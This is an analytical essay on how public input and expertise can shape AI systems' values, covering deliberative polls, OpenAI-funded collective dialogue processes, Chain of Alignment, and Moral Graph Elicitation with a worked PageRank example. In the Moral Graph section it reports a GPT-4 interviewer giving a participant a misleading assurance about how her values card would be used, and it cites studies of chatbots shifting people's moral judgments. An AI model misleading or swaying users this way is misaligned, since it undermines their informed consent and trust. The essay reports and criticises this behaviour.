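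On the fourth point, experts could prevent coercion by ensuring that people can choose among several assistants with different values. They could also handle moral uncertainty by estimating how likely each moral theory is to be true and choosing the action with the best expected result across all of them. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and democratic methods may each be insufficient alone, and suggest combining them for at least some uses, with safeguards against monopolies.

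Being able to switch assistants also weakens the complaint about equal standing. Kolodny counts conditions like this among the "tempering factors" that make unequal power less objectionable. Someone who dislikes an expert panel's advice on abortion can ask another assistant or a friend, so she has little reason to regard the panel as her superior.

Switching assistants, however, helps little if they all give the same advice or if a school or clinic offers only one. It also does nothing for third parties. A landlord can replace an assistant that advises him on how to treat his tenants, but the tenants can't. The case for an equal say is therefore strongest where a system is hard to avoid or affects people who never chose it, and much weaker for one product among many.

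### Feeling heard and accepting a loss

Political scientists call the willingness of people on the losing side of a vote to accept the result losers' consent. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI tools could increase it. They recruited 181 Americans to vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and a strong priority for domestic over foreign applicants.

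The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions, and later explored a visualisation of other people's views. A second group had only the interview, a third saw only the visualisation, and the fourth only voted. The visualisation charted each interviewee by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. Participants who saw it had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, and could listen to recordings of those people describing their experiences.

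Every participant then learned that the decision had gone against them. The researchers had arranged this to see how people react to losing.

The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary from person to person), but it did not significantly increase their trust in the process. Among people who had not been interviewed, the visualisation raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. It also seemed to make them more willing to comply, but this effect was smaller and less certain. Trust in the process rose even though measured support for the proposals did not change.

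Combining the two tools did not produce more trust. Among interviewees, the visualisation raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that they may have felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. An organiser who asks people for their life stories and then decides against them may therefore gain less goodwill than expected.

The experiment also shows that people can feel a process is fair even when it isn't legitimate. The votes had no effect on the result, and the researchers chose which profiles each person saw so that the average support on the chart matched the planned loss. Supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage each saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with them. In later interviews, two participants raised well-founded doubts. One, who had not seen the visualisation, suspected that the process was "rigged". The other, who had seen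 it, wondered whether the percentages were real, but felt reassured after hearing their own recording.

This was a reasonable way to study reactions to losing, and Fulay and colleagues do not present the simulated votes as a real decision. Learning why others disagree can be a good reason to accept a loss, so the result does not show that the visualisation deceives people when the votes are real.

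### Input and binding power

Equal votes also matter less if whoever organised the vote can ignore the result. In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein described participation as a ladder. At the bottom, organisers stage participation so that decisions they have already made look legitimate. In the middle, they inform or consult people but need not act on what they hear, which Arnstein called tokenism. At the top, citizens share or control the decision. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to the written principles that guide AI models. They want organisers to state openly how much power participants have, but they don't consider consultation illegitimate. OpenAI's 2025 survey and Anthropic's dialogues with scholars and clergy both belong in the middle of the ladder.

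Beltoft and colleagues propose a more binding process for models that countries build for their own citizens. Any citizen could suggest a principle or challenge an existing one, and a committee of developers and randomly chosen citizens would decide. If a disagreement persisted after discussion, the document would record the minority's version alongside the main one. The view of the 60 would then appear in the text even if they lost the vote, but the developers would still have to decide what the model does when the two versions conflict.

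A simulation of the plan used 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of whom were developers. The process kept harmful principles below a tenth of the document in nearly all runs until more than 55 per cent of the citizens were trying to insert them. When at least three quarters of the citizens were trying to sabotage the process by various means, the number of developers on the committee decided the outcome. With developers in half the seats, a typical run ended with 42 per cent of the principles harmful. Almost none were harmful when developers held three quarters of the seats, and almost all were when they held a quarter.

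But the developers in the simulation always acted in good faith, so adding more of them was bound to make the process safer. If they had put profit first, giving them more seats would have looked dangerous. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that giving developers a large majority would leave citizens with less real power.

The complaint about equal standing therefore applies first to whoever makes the final decision. If a company consults 1,000 people and gives each one vote, they are equal to each other, but the company ranks above them. Giving the 60 three votes each would change the advice the company receives, but the company could ignore it just as easily.

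## The case for dividing the work between the public and experts

Most decisions involve choosing an aim and then finding a way to achieve it, and these steps may call for different people. People who defend equal votes and people who would give experts more votes both tend to treat the two steps as one. A third position separates them, giving the public equal votes on the aims and leaving the methods to experts.

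### Citizens choose the aims

Thomas Christiano, who values equal votes because everyone can see that they are equal, also defends this division. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, Christiano (2015) explains that he wanted citizens to control society and still have the time they need for work and family. He therefore proposes that citizens choose the aims and the rest of the political system faithfully pursue them. The aims have to be definite enough to guide policy, and when two conflict, citizens also have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

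Christiano accepts that some people may know more than others about which aims to choose, and that individuals can recognise and listen to them. But the public as a whole does not accept any standard of moral expertise that could be used to rank people officially.

In the abortion example, all 1,000 participants would vote on how much the assistant should value the woman's own decision compared with the support of people she trusts. Counsellors would then work out which replies achieve that balance. The 60 people who had faced the choice would have no extra votes, but they could advise on the replies if the organisers counted experience as expertise.

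Citizens can't easily check whether experts are doing what they asked. Christiano at first thought it was enough that experts actually pursued the public's aims. In *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, Prijić-Samaržija (2015) called for further safeguards. In response, Christiano accepted that citizens also need good reason to believe that experts are pursuing those aims. He thinks they can have this without becoming experts. An economist can explain a theory to a policy analyst, who can explain it to a journalist, who can explain it to readers. Rival experts also have an incentive to expose each other's mistakes.

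Ivanković (2015) points out in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* that even in this theory, citizens mostly choose between packages of aims that parties and other organisations have prepared, and that experts may filter out aims that conflict with scientific findings.

### Experts brief the public

Experts can also inform the public before it votes. In a deliberative poll, a method that James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, the organisers survey a random sample of citizens. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other, before answering the same survey again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of these polls. A citizens' assembly uses a similar sample, but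 usually meets for longer and writes recommendations.

America in One Room, one of the best-documented polls, brought more than 500 registered voters to Dallas over a long weekend in 2019 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The Christian Science Monitor's *What happens when America is condensed into one room?* describes the 55-page handbook each participant received, which gave arguments for and against every proposal. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, compares the participants with a control group that answered the same questions without taking part.

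The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' views narrowed significantly on 22 of the 47 proposals, according to Participedia, an online database of public participation. Democrats' feelings towards Republicans also warmed by 13 points, and Republicans' towards Democrats by 14, according to *America in One Room*, a page by NORC, the research organisation that polled the participants.

The control group makes it likely that the weekend caused these changes, but it can't show whether the handbook, the experts or the conversations were responsible. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) notes that participants ultimately went back to their old views, although they remained more likely to engage in civil society. But *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues) still found significant differences in how people intended to vote about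 a year after the event.

In 2017 a South Korean state commission asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, after work on them had stopped. In the last survey, 59.5 per cent wanted construction to resume, and the commission recommended this (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). But the balance of opinion had hardly moved, as figures in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) show that 57 per cent of the panel members who took a side in the first survey already favoured resuming. Deliberation seems mainly to have helped undecided people make up their minds.

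In the same final survey, 53.2 per cent wanted South Korea to rely less on nuclear power, Power Magazine reported. People could hold both views without contradiction because the reactors were already about 30 per cent complete. Under Christiano's division, the public would have set the country's energy aims and experts would have decided what to do about the reactors. The panel considered both questions, so a deliberative poll gives the public more power than Christiano's scheme.

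But it gives that power only to the people who take part. The philosopher Cristina Lafont criticises both rule by experts and rule by randomly chosen panels as "shortcuts", according to Equality by Lot's *Lafont* (2020), a notice of her book. Someone who wasn't on the panel has learned nothing from its discussions and may see no reason to defer to it.

### From public statements to an AI policy

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, wanted many of the benefits of a citizens' assembly without its cost, which can run to millions of dollars. They used Remesh, the platform on which the United Nations has run more than 60 online dialogues, by the count in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. As part of an OpenAI programme on democratic input, they developed guidelines for how AI assistants should handle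 medical advice, vaccine information, and wars. Each set took about two weeks and $10,000:

1. Between 250 and 300 Americans learn about the issue, answer open questions and vote on each other's answers. Nobody can vote on everything, so software predicts the missing votes.
2. The software ranks each answer by its support in the demographic group that likes it least. GPT-4 turns the highest-ranked answers into 30 to 40 policy clauses, and the organisers choose 7 to 15 of them.
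3. Experts suggest corrections, and the organisers revise the policy.
4. Another 250 to 300 people comment on it, and the organisers revise it again. They also collect popular reasons for and against the policy.
5. About 1,000 people read the policy and these reasons, and then vote.

The medical policy received 75 per cent support, the vaccine policy 78 per cent and the policy on wars 81 per cent. Support was at least 70 per cent in every demographic group the researchers compared.

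One change to the medical policy shows what the experts contributed. The first draft required assistants to use "trusted sources" without saying which ones. Doctors suggested a ranking, with guidelines from medical societies at the top and individual doctors' opinions at the bottom. Only 64 per cent of voters supported the resulting clause, compared with 81 per cent for one requiring the assistant to say that it isn't a doctor. The same ranking got 73 per cent in the vaccine policy. Ranking sources means telling people whom to trust, so it isn't a purely technical matter. The clause stayed in the policy because the final vote measured support but didn't remove clauses.

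Klingefjord and colleagues cite this method as an example of pre-selection. That description fits the third step, since the organisers found the experts through their personal networks. But the experts joined only after the public had supplied the ideas, and the public judged the experts' changes. A rare insight is more likely to disappear in the second step, where an answer needs support from every demographic group.

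### Separating objectives from rules

Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, came closer to Christiano's division. They argue that when people vote on how an AI system should behave, their votes mix what they want with what they expect to happen. They model a person's support for a reply as roughly

support ≈ Σⱼ vⱼ × Δpⱼ,

where vⱼ is how much the person values objective j, and Δpⱼ is how much they expect the reply to change the chance of achieving it.

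Suppose a participant cares equally about two objectives for a woman considering an abortion: that she has someone to talk to, and that nobody pressures her. The participant expects that suggesting the woman talk to her mother would raise the chance of the first by 30 percentage points and lower the chance of the second by 10, so the participant favours the suggestion (0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2). A counsellor with the same values might expect a gain of 10 points and a loss of 30, and so oppose it (0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2). Konya and colleagues want the public to supply the values and experts to supply the predictions.

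They tested this on three kinds of mental health requests: general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. About 600 Americans took part in two groups of roughly 300, along with seven mental health experts. The first group submitted more than 1,000 statements about good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. GPT-4 then drafted objectives from statements that had the estimated support of about half of every demographic group.

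The experts reworded these drafts in a workshop, and the second group voted on the new versions. To pass, an objective needed more than 75 per cent support overall and more than 66 per cent in every demographic group. The researchers call these thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". The thresholds made little difference to the overall impression of agreement, because 96 to 98 per cent of voters supported each set of objectives as a whole. Support was at least 92 per cent in every group, including people worried about AI, who were underrepresented in the sample.

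Konya and colleagues contrast this with 76 per cent support for an earlier mental health policy, and suspect that people agree more easily on objectives than on policies. But the 2023 study had no separate mental health policy. The figure matches support for one clause of its medical policy, under which assistants should respond kindly in a crisis and suggest a helpline. The two studies also differed in topic and wording, so we can't conclude from the comparison that separating objectives from methods produced the extra agreement.

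The experts then worked with GPT-4 to write between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of request. One rule forbids the assistant from promising that a recommendation will improve a user's symptoms. Several experts judged whether each rule would help, hurt or not affect each objective. The researchers subtracted the share who expected harm from the share who expected help, which gave an average of only 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. This low average may be less of a concern because a useful rule can help with a few objectives and not affect the rest.

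Finally, the language model GPT-4o graded how well a reply followed each rule, from −1 to 1. The reply's score was the average of its grades, with more weight given to rules that the experts expected to help more. For example, a reply that fully follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and fully breaks one with a weight of 0.2 scores (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5.

The researchers compared these scores with experts' ratings of how well 65 replies served the objectives, and found a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Using equal weights instead of the experts' weights lowered the correlation only to 0.83. Software can therefore apply such rules much as experts would. The researchers did not measure what happened to users, so they could not tell whether the rules help anyone.

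### Where ends and means mix

Under the division of work, the seven experts' job was to write rules, but they also reworded the public's objectives before the vote. Konya and colleagues say they held the second vote partly to catch any departure from what the first group had wanted.

That vote could reveal a change people disliked, but was less likely to reveal an omission, because voters saw only the experts' version. If the first group had asked the assistant to respect the woman's faith and the experts had changed this to respecting her "background", nearly everyone might have supported either wording. Putting both on the ballot would have been a better test. The 2023 process also let members of the public comment on the experts' draft before the final vote, but the 2024 process did not.

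Near-unanimous support also suggests that the objectives settled few disagreements. Hardly anyone would vote against the user avoiding impulsive actions or the assistant showing compassion, and looking for broad agreement tends to favour objectives worded like these. In the abortion example, both sides could support the objective that the woman makes a decision she won't regret and still disagree about whether the assistant should send her to people she trusts. The experts would then settle that disagreement by writing a rule, and the public would never vote on it.

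Defenders can answer that objectives don't need to be precise if the rules are. This answer works when the remaining disagreement is about facts, such as whether talking to family usually reduces regret. When the disagreement is about priorities, Christiano's own conditions require citizens to decide. Participants in the 2024 study ranked the objectives, but the researchers gave them all equal weight in the automated scores because nearly everyone supported them. A rule that served the public's last choice therefore counted as much as one that served its first. Weighting the objectives by rank would partly fix this.

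Experts' views about means can depend on their own values too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health questions. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure where 1 is perfect, well below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews revealed one approach that put safety first, another that stressed keeping the user engaged, and a third that gave more weight to culture. An average of the ratings might match none of these approaches.

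This makes the correlation of 0.84 weaker evidence, since Konya and colleagues also averaged experts' ratings. The psychiatrists, though, were not judging replies against objectives the public had approved. They might have agreed more if someone had told them how much risk to accept to keep a user talking. But clearer instructions would probably not remove all disagreement. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) observes that people who evaluate AI behaviour can disagree about how to apply a principle even when its wording seems clear.

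The public and experts could also split the work in other ways. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* suggests that experts could handle some situations and the public others. Alternatively, the public could list the considerations that matter, and experts could add missing ones or veto some. Letting experts add considerations seems safer than giving them a veto, because the public can still reject an addition in a later vote.

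### Who writes the briefing

Whoever briefs the voters can influence what they choose. Ivanković is concerned about framing effects, in which a different description of the same options changes what people choose. A briefing could say that nine in ten women were glad they had talked to their families, or that one in ten regretted it. Both statements could be accurate, but they might lead to different votes. Konya and colleagues list the organisers' power, including the power to decide how to educate participants, among the limitations of their 2023 process.

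Defenders of deliberative polls reply that opposing sides can share control of the briefing. For the Korean panel's 70-page sourcebook, the organising committee wrote one chapter on the process and one on nuclear power. Major organisations on each side wrote the chapters for and against finishing the reactors, according to Participedia. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) reported that competing experts also gave lectures and answered questions. In the online polls that *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses, participants themselves draft and rank the questions for the experts. Christiano also expects open argument between opponents to reduce manipulation, though he concedes that the problem needs more work.

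These measures stop one side from controlling all the information, but somebody still decides which sides to include. In the abortion example, a briefing with one chapter on respecting the woman's decision and another on sending her to people she trusts might leave out the possibility that someone is pressuring her to decide.

Hewitt and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether results depend on a particular briefing. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six chatbots. Most participants discussed proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, while a control group discussed travel. Average opinion among those who discussed the proposals tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls, and the control group showed no such pattern. This suggests that the changes in the polls were not due only to how one team wrote its materials. But chatbots and briefing writers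 may draw on the same mainstream sources, so they could share a slant.

The chatbot conversations left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans almost unchanged, while in the original polls it had shrunk by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Meeting people who disagree may therefore help narrow the gap in a way that information alone does not.

### AI as moderator and as substitute

AI could make deliberation between people cheaper. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that participants on Stanford's platform rated discussions with an AI moderator as highly as those with a human one on several measures. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants worked through an issue with AI guidance before discussing it. The most extreme members of their groups then moved closer together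 than those in the other two conditions, but overall opinion didn't shift any more than it did in those conditions.

More agreement isn't always the right goal. For *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) had 28 Montréal residents rate images of streets, with some discussion in small groups. Discussion increased agreement on some criteria, but disagreements remained, and Mushkani recommends that cities record these instead of hiding them in an average. A similar record in the 2024 process would have shown the experts where the public had not reached a decision.

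Replacing the public with AI works much less well. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tested AI agents built from the survey records of real members of the Korean panel. After three rounds of debate, between 31 and 49 per cent (depending on the version) of the agents that chose a side supported resuming construction, compared with 59 per cent of the real panel. If the commission had followed the agents' majority, it would have recommended cancelling the reactors.

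## The case for letting expertise emerge from open participation

Giving experts extra votes, or leaving the methods to them, requires someone to decide beforehand who the experts are. Klingefjord and colleagues think a group can skip this decision. Participants contribute values and then judge which are wiser than others. If one person has an unusual insight, the rest can recognise it when they read it, without anyone having to check that person's credentials.

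All three researchers belong to the Meaning Alignment Institute, which published its plan for the method in August 2023. The institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* describes democracy as a way for wisdom to "percolate up" from anywhere in society. One of its examples is a doctor with an exceptional bedside manner. Few participants would come up with the doctor's approach to advising people in difficulty, but many might see that it is better than their own.

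The 2024 paper compares this to filling an unusual job. An employer could ask everyone in the world to vote for a candidate, or could ask everyone to name the best person they know and then follow the chain of referrals. The chain can end at someone most people have never heard of.

The method therefore assumes that people can recognise a wiser value they would not have thought of themselves. This is plausible in some areas, since many people who can't write a good joke still know one when they hear it. But Viehoff's objection to rule by experts applies here too, because people who can't tell good advice from bad may also fail to see which of two values is wiser.

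### From an interview to a values card

Klingefjord and colleagues' method, Moral Graph Elicitation, starts with an interview because most people, when asked about their values, answer with slogans, rules or goals. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the researchers define values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might want a place that is open and that is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the wish for quiet reflects a value, because being open is just a practical requirement.

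The interviewer is a chatbot running on GPT-4. If participants say that an assistant should follow a rule, the chatbot may ask which value the rule protects. It can also ask about a time when they lived by that value, or about someone they admire for doing so. In the trial, 97 per cent of participants finished this step with a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to.

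The list makes a card more precise than a word like "honesty". One honest person may concentrate on how strong their evidence is, and another on how the listener might misunderstand them. The researchers treat these as two different values.

One published transcript shows the interview's strengths and a serious problem with it. The participant, a Christian, first said that an abortion would be murder. The chatbot's questions led her to recall a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. The chatbot then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that helping a Muslim or a Buddhist do so would violate her own faith. The chatbot replied that her card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", and she accepted the card for fellow Christians only.

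That answer was misleading, because the exercise was meant to find values for a model that everyone would use. The card in the transcript also doesn't mention her condition. The institute had listed "leading the witness" among the dangers of its plan, meaning the chatbot might give people cards that don't represent their position.

Next, software merges duplicates. It looks for existing cards similar to the new one, and a language model judges whether people following either card would pay attention to exactly the same things. If so, the participant sees the existing card instead and says how well it fits. In a later check, 95 per cent of participants said their merged card represented them well.

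### Stories and arrows

The cards alone don't show which value should take priority, so participants also compare the values. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value "wiser" than another in a given situation if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. This may be because the wiser value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it against other concerns.

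Participants would find this definition hard to apply directly, so GPT-4 turns each comparison into a story about someone who moves from one value to another. GPT-4 first works out what both values were really about, then what the person came to understand about the old value, and then how each item on the old card changes.

One story concerns a parent's question about a 10-year-old who won't do his homework. The narrator used to believe in discipline and pushed through routines, but felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research, and the narrator concluded that curiosity is a more enjoyable and lasting way to grow. The story links the cards "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity".

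Each participant reads three stories, which software selects for their similarity to the participant's own value. They say whether the person in each story became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. If a majority agrees that the person did, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one, and these arrows form a moral graph. Each arrow applies only in a particular context, such as when motivation is a problem.

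The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial, describes a stricter rule: the researchers dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too mixed. Of 71 possible arrows with enough votes to judge, they dropped two because participants disagreed about which value was wiser. The 2024 paper reports 100 arrows and mentions only the majority rule, so the researchers may have relaxed their standard.

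### How PageRank picks a winner

To find the wisest values in the graph, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A value's score is the share of time that an imaginary reader wandering through the graph would spend on it in the long run. At each step, the reader follows a random arrow from the current value 85 per cent of the time and jumps to a random value the other 15 per cent. If no arrows leave the current value, the reader always jumps. The 85 per cent figure, called the damping factor, is the usual setting.

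Suppose 100 people contribute four values. Fifty choose A, 30 choose B, 15 choose C and 5 choose D. When they judge the stories, majorities agree that C is wiser than both A and B, and that D is wiser than C. The arrows are therefore A→C, B→C and C→D.

Every value gets the same basic score, x, from random jumps. No arrows point to A or B, so each scores x. C also receives 85 per cent of the scores of A and B, and D receives 85 per cent of the score of C:

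C = x + 0.85 × 2x = 2.7x

D = x + 0.85 × 2.7x ≈ 3.3x

The four scores must add up to 1, so x is about 0.125.

| Value | First choices | Score | Score without the arrow C→D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| B | 30 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| C | 15 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| D | 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

D wins with 5 per cent of first choices, whereas A would win an ordinary vote. Nobody had to identify D's five first-choice voters as experts or give them extra votes.

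But this is still majority rule, applied to comparisons instead of first choices. Each answer about a story counts the same, whoever gives it, so the method is a form of equal voting. The claim that equal voting cannot use expert knowledge is therefore too broad. The method changes the question people vote on, and a minority can win only if it persuades a majority of those who judge the relevant story.

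Some answers also affect the result much more than others. D would still win without the arrow A→C, with a score of 0.40, but C would win without the arrow C→D. The winner therefore depends on the few people who happen to judge whether D is wiser than C.

In the trial, 500 people judging three stories each would have given 1,500 answers, or at most 15 per arrow on average. If 60 per cent of the public agreed with a story, a majority of 15 randomly chosen participants would agree with it only about 79 per cent of the time. The participants judging a story aren't chosen at random, because people see stories close to their own values. If the 15 judges of C→D were the five people who chose D and ten who chose C, D would need the support of only three of those ten for a majority.

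Failing to merge duplicates can also change the winner. Suppose a fifth card, E, expresses the same value as D, but the software doesn't merge them, and participants agree that D and E are each wiser than C. C's weight is then split between D and E, which get 0.24 each, so C wins with 0.30 even though participants judged it less wise than both.

The problem comes partly from using a method designed for web pages. Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *PageRank as a Weak Tournament Solution*, studied PageRank as a way to choose a winner from two-way contests. They warn that an unbeaten option can fail to win if its weight is shared equally among all the options, as is common for web pages, so they let it keep its weight. In the example, D and E would then tie for first with 0.43 each, and C would fall to 0.08. They also prove that in their version, an option in first place stays there if it wins another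 contest.

*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) shows that a modified PageRank can work well in ordinary elections. In tests on nearly 2,000 ranked-choice elections and more than 20,000 online polls, the method selected the option that beat every other in head-to-head comparisons whenever there was one. But it uses voters' preferences between all pairs of options. The 85 values in the moral graph form 3,570 pairs, and 100 arrows cover fewer than 3 per cent of them. Many of the missing pairs concern different questions, but a winning value may still never have been compared with most of its rivals.

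### Votes that people did not cast

PageRank fills these gaps by assuming that judgments carry over from one person to the next. In the 2023 plan's example, Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser than hers. The institute argues that Alice has in effect endorsed Betty's judgment on the subject, so Alice's vote should also support Carla's value.

This doesn't necessarily follow. Alice may admire Betty's value because it gives more weight to the woman's faith, while Betty prefers Carla's because it gives more weight to her independence. Alice could still think Carla's value is worse than her own. In the example with four values, nobody compared A directly with D, and the 50 people who chose A might all have rejected D.

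The institute acknowledged in its plan that there may be "a trade-off between democratic legitimacy and wisdom" here. Counting only direct votes would be most legitimate. Following longer chains of judgments might find wiser values, but it would give people less reason to accept the result as their own. The institute suggested an adjustable limit on how far to follow the chains, so its own plan did not entirely avoid the trade-off, though the 2024 paper says it is not fundamental.

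### What participants thought of the trial

The 500 participants matched the American population in age, sex and political affiliation, and typically finished in 15 minutes. Besides the questions about abortion and homework, they could choose one about the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The resulting graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle, whose arrows the researchers ignored.

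Participants agreed on some fairly specific improvements. For example, they thought it wiser for an assistant to help people find mentors or explore their options than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints, and wiser still to help them think critically about those viewpoints. In some cases, Republicans and Democrats started with different values but agreed that a third was wiser than either.

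In an extra step, participants saw values from all three questions and picked the ones they thought would be wise for their own. They picked values from other questions as often as those from their own, about 38 per cent of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are general enough to suit almost any question, which would bring back the problem of vague principles.

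The researchers showed participants their own value with two neighbours from the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought their value's position was fair. But an appendix to the paper describes the 89 per cent as the share of people with a less wise value who endorsed the wiser one over their own. These are different findings, because someone could easily think their value's position was fair without preferring the value above it.

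The paper also cites this result as support for the assumption that judgments carry over, at least for one step. But each participant saw only the immediate neighbours of their value. A proper test would show people a value two or more arrows away, which they had never compared with their own, and ask whether it was wiser than theirs.

For comparison, the researchers ran two discussions on Polis, each with about 300 Americans. One repeated the exercise by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, and the other asked the abortion question. Participants in the moral graph trial gave higher ratings than the Polis participants did on every survey question about legitimacy that the researchers compared.

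This shows that people liked the whole experience better, but not that the arrows were the reason. Only the moral graph participants had a personal interview, and in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, an interview made people feel more heard even though their votes had no effect. The Polis discussion about abortion also started from 25 opening replies from the moral graph interviews, given before the chatbot had asked for the reasons behind them. A better comparison would give everyone the same interview and then have half of them vote on the cards in the ordinary way.

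Participants also judged only the process, because no model had yet been trained on the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once a graph has consequences that some people dislike.

### Whether expertise rose to the top

Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the method brings out expertise, using first-hand experience as a sign of it. They focused on "Informed Autonomy", the most common value in the 60 conversations with people who had had or considered an abortion. It came up in only about 13 of those conversations.

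As more participants' judgments came in, Informed Autonomy rose to the top of the ranking under PageRank but slipped slightly under a count of direct votes. One would expect this pattern if a wider public recognised an insight that had begun with a few people.

However, the paper follows only this one value. People with the same kind of experience produced 19 other values, and most of the 60 conversations led to one of those. The woman who accepted "Religious Adherence" had once expected to have an abortion, so her conversation was probably among the 60. If that experience made her an expert, the method still ranked her value below another religious one, "Faith-anchored personal growth", which puts more weight on a person's own conscience.

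It is also unclear whether people with first-hand experience were more likely than others to express Informed Autonomy. Respect for a woman's own decision is a common view in debates about abortion, and many participants without that experience may have expressed it too. To show that the method brings out expertise, the researchers would need to compare how often each group expressed the value. They would also need to track the values that were most common among people without experience. If those rose just as much, the rise of Informed Autonomy would be poor evidence that the method favours experts.

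The people with experience also may not have been a small minority. If the three questions were equally popular, about 167 participants discussed abortion, and the 60 were more than a third of them. That would be a much easier test than the earlier example, in which they were 60 of 1,000.

Even a clear result would not show whether the winning value was wise. In the trial, Klingefjord and colleagues let experience stand in for expertise and participants' approval for wisdom, with no independent measure of either. As a partial check, researchers could show replies based on different values to women who had faced the decision, without saying which value had won, and ask which reply would have helped them most.

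### How much the stories persuade

GPT-4 had a large influence on the result. It conducted the interviews, wrote the cards and stories, and grouped values for comparison. The researchers instructed it to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants read an argument only for the new value.

A competent writer could reverse the story about discipline and curiosity. The narrator could start by chasing every new interest and finishing nothing, then learn from a piano teacher that regular practice makes curiosity worthwhile. Many readers might agree that this person had become wiser too. If so, the direction of the arrow would depend on which story GPT-4 wrote.

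Other research gives reason to worry about this. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people were asked whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, and ChatGPT's advice influenced their answers even when it included no argument. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants judged eight immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Talking to a chatbot changed their judgments, and the change was still there about two weeks later.

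Neither study used stories like those in the trial, so they don't show how much GPT-4 swayed the trial's participants. But they make the low level of disagreement less reassuring. People might agree on the direction of an arrow because one value is wiser, or because they all read the same persuasive story.

Klingefjord and colleagues accept that model bias is a weakness and say more work is needed to measure it. They suggest eventually replacing the generated stories with accounts of how real users changed their minds. Researchers could also check for bias by writing each story in both directions, showing the two versions to different people, and keeping only the arrows whose direction holds in both.

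The method is also unsuited to conflicts in which one side must lose. If two groups are competing for power, each can call its own value the wiser one, and there may be no third value that satisfies both. The researchers expect such conflicts to appear as cycles in the graph, and would handle them by voting or by giving different users separate models. But a large majority could judge every story in its own favour, in which case the graph would contain no cycle and the conflict would go undetected.

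### What has happened since

The trial included only Americans, and the researchers say they don't yet know whether the method works in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. When the paper came out in March 2024, they were also training a model on a new, larger moral graph and hoped to learn soon whether users would prefer it.

Later that year the institute released a small language model that marks which parts of its replies draw on which values. Software generated the model's training conversations, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, the page that accompanies the model, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer trains an AI system on values that the public has ranked. In *Wise AI*, a request for funding, Klingefjord had promised an evaluation by crowd workers and an academic paper. The final report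 on that page gives no results, and the institute released the model without a paper.

In December 2025 the three researchers and many co-authors published *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI developers and institutions need "thick models of value". These set limits on what counts as a value and can record how values are related. A list of preferences can't distinguish what people care about from an addiction or a response to social pressure. It can show that a society stopped accepting slavery, but not that this was an improvement. Unstructured text is too vague, because a principle such as "The AI should be fun" can mean almost anything.

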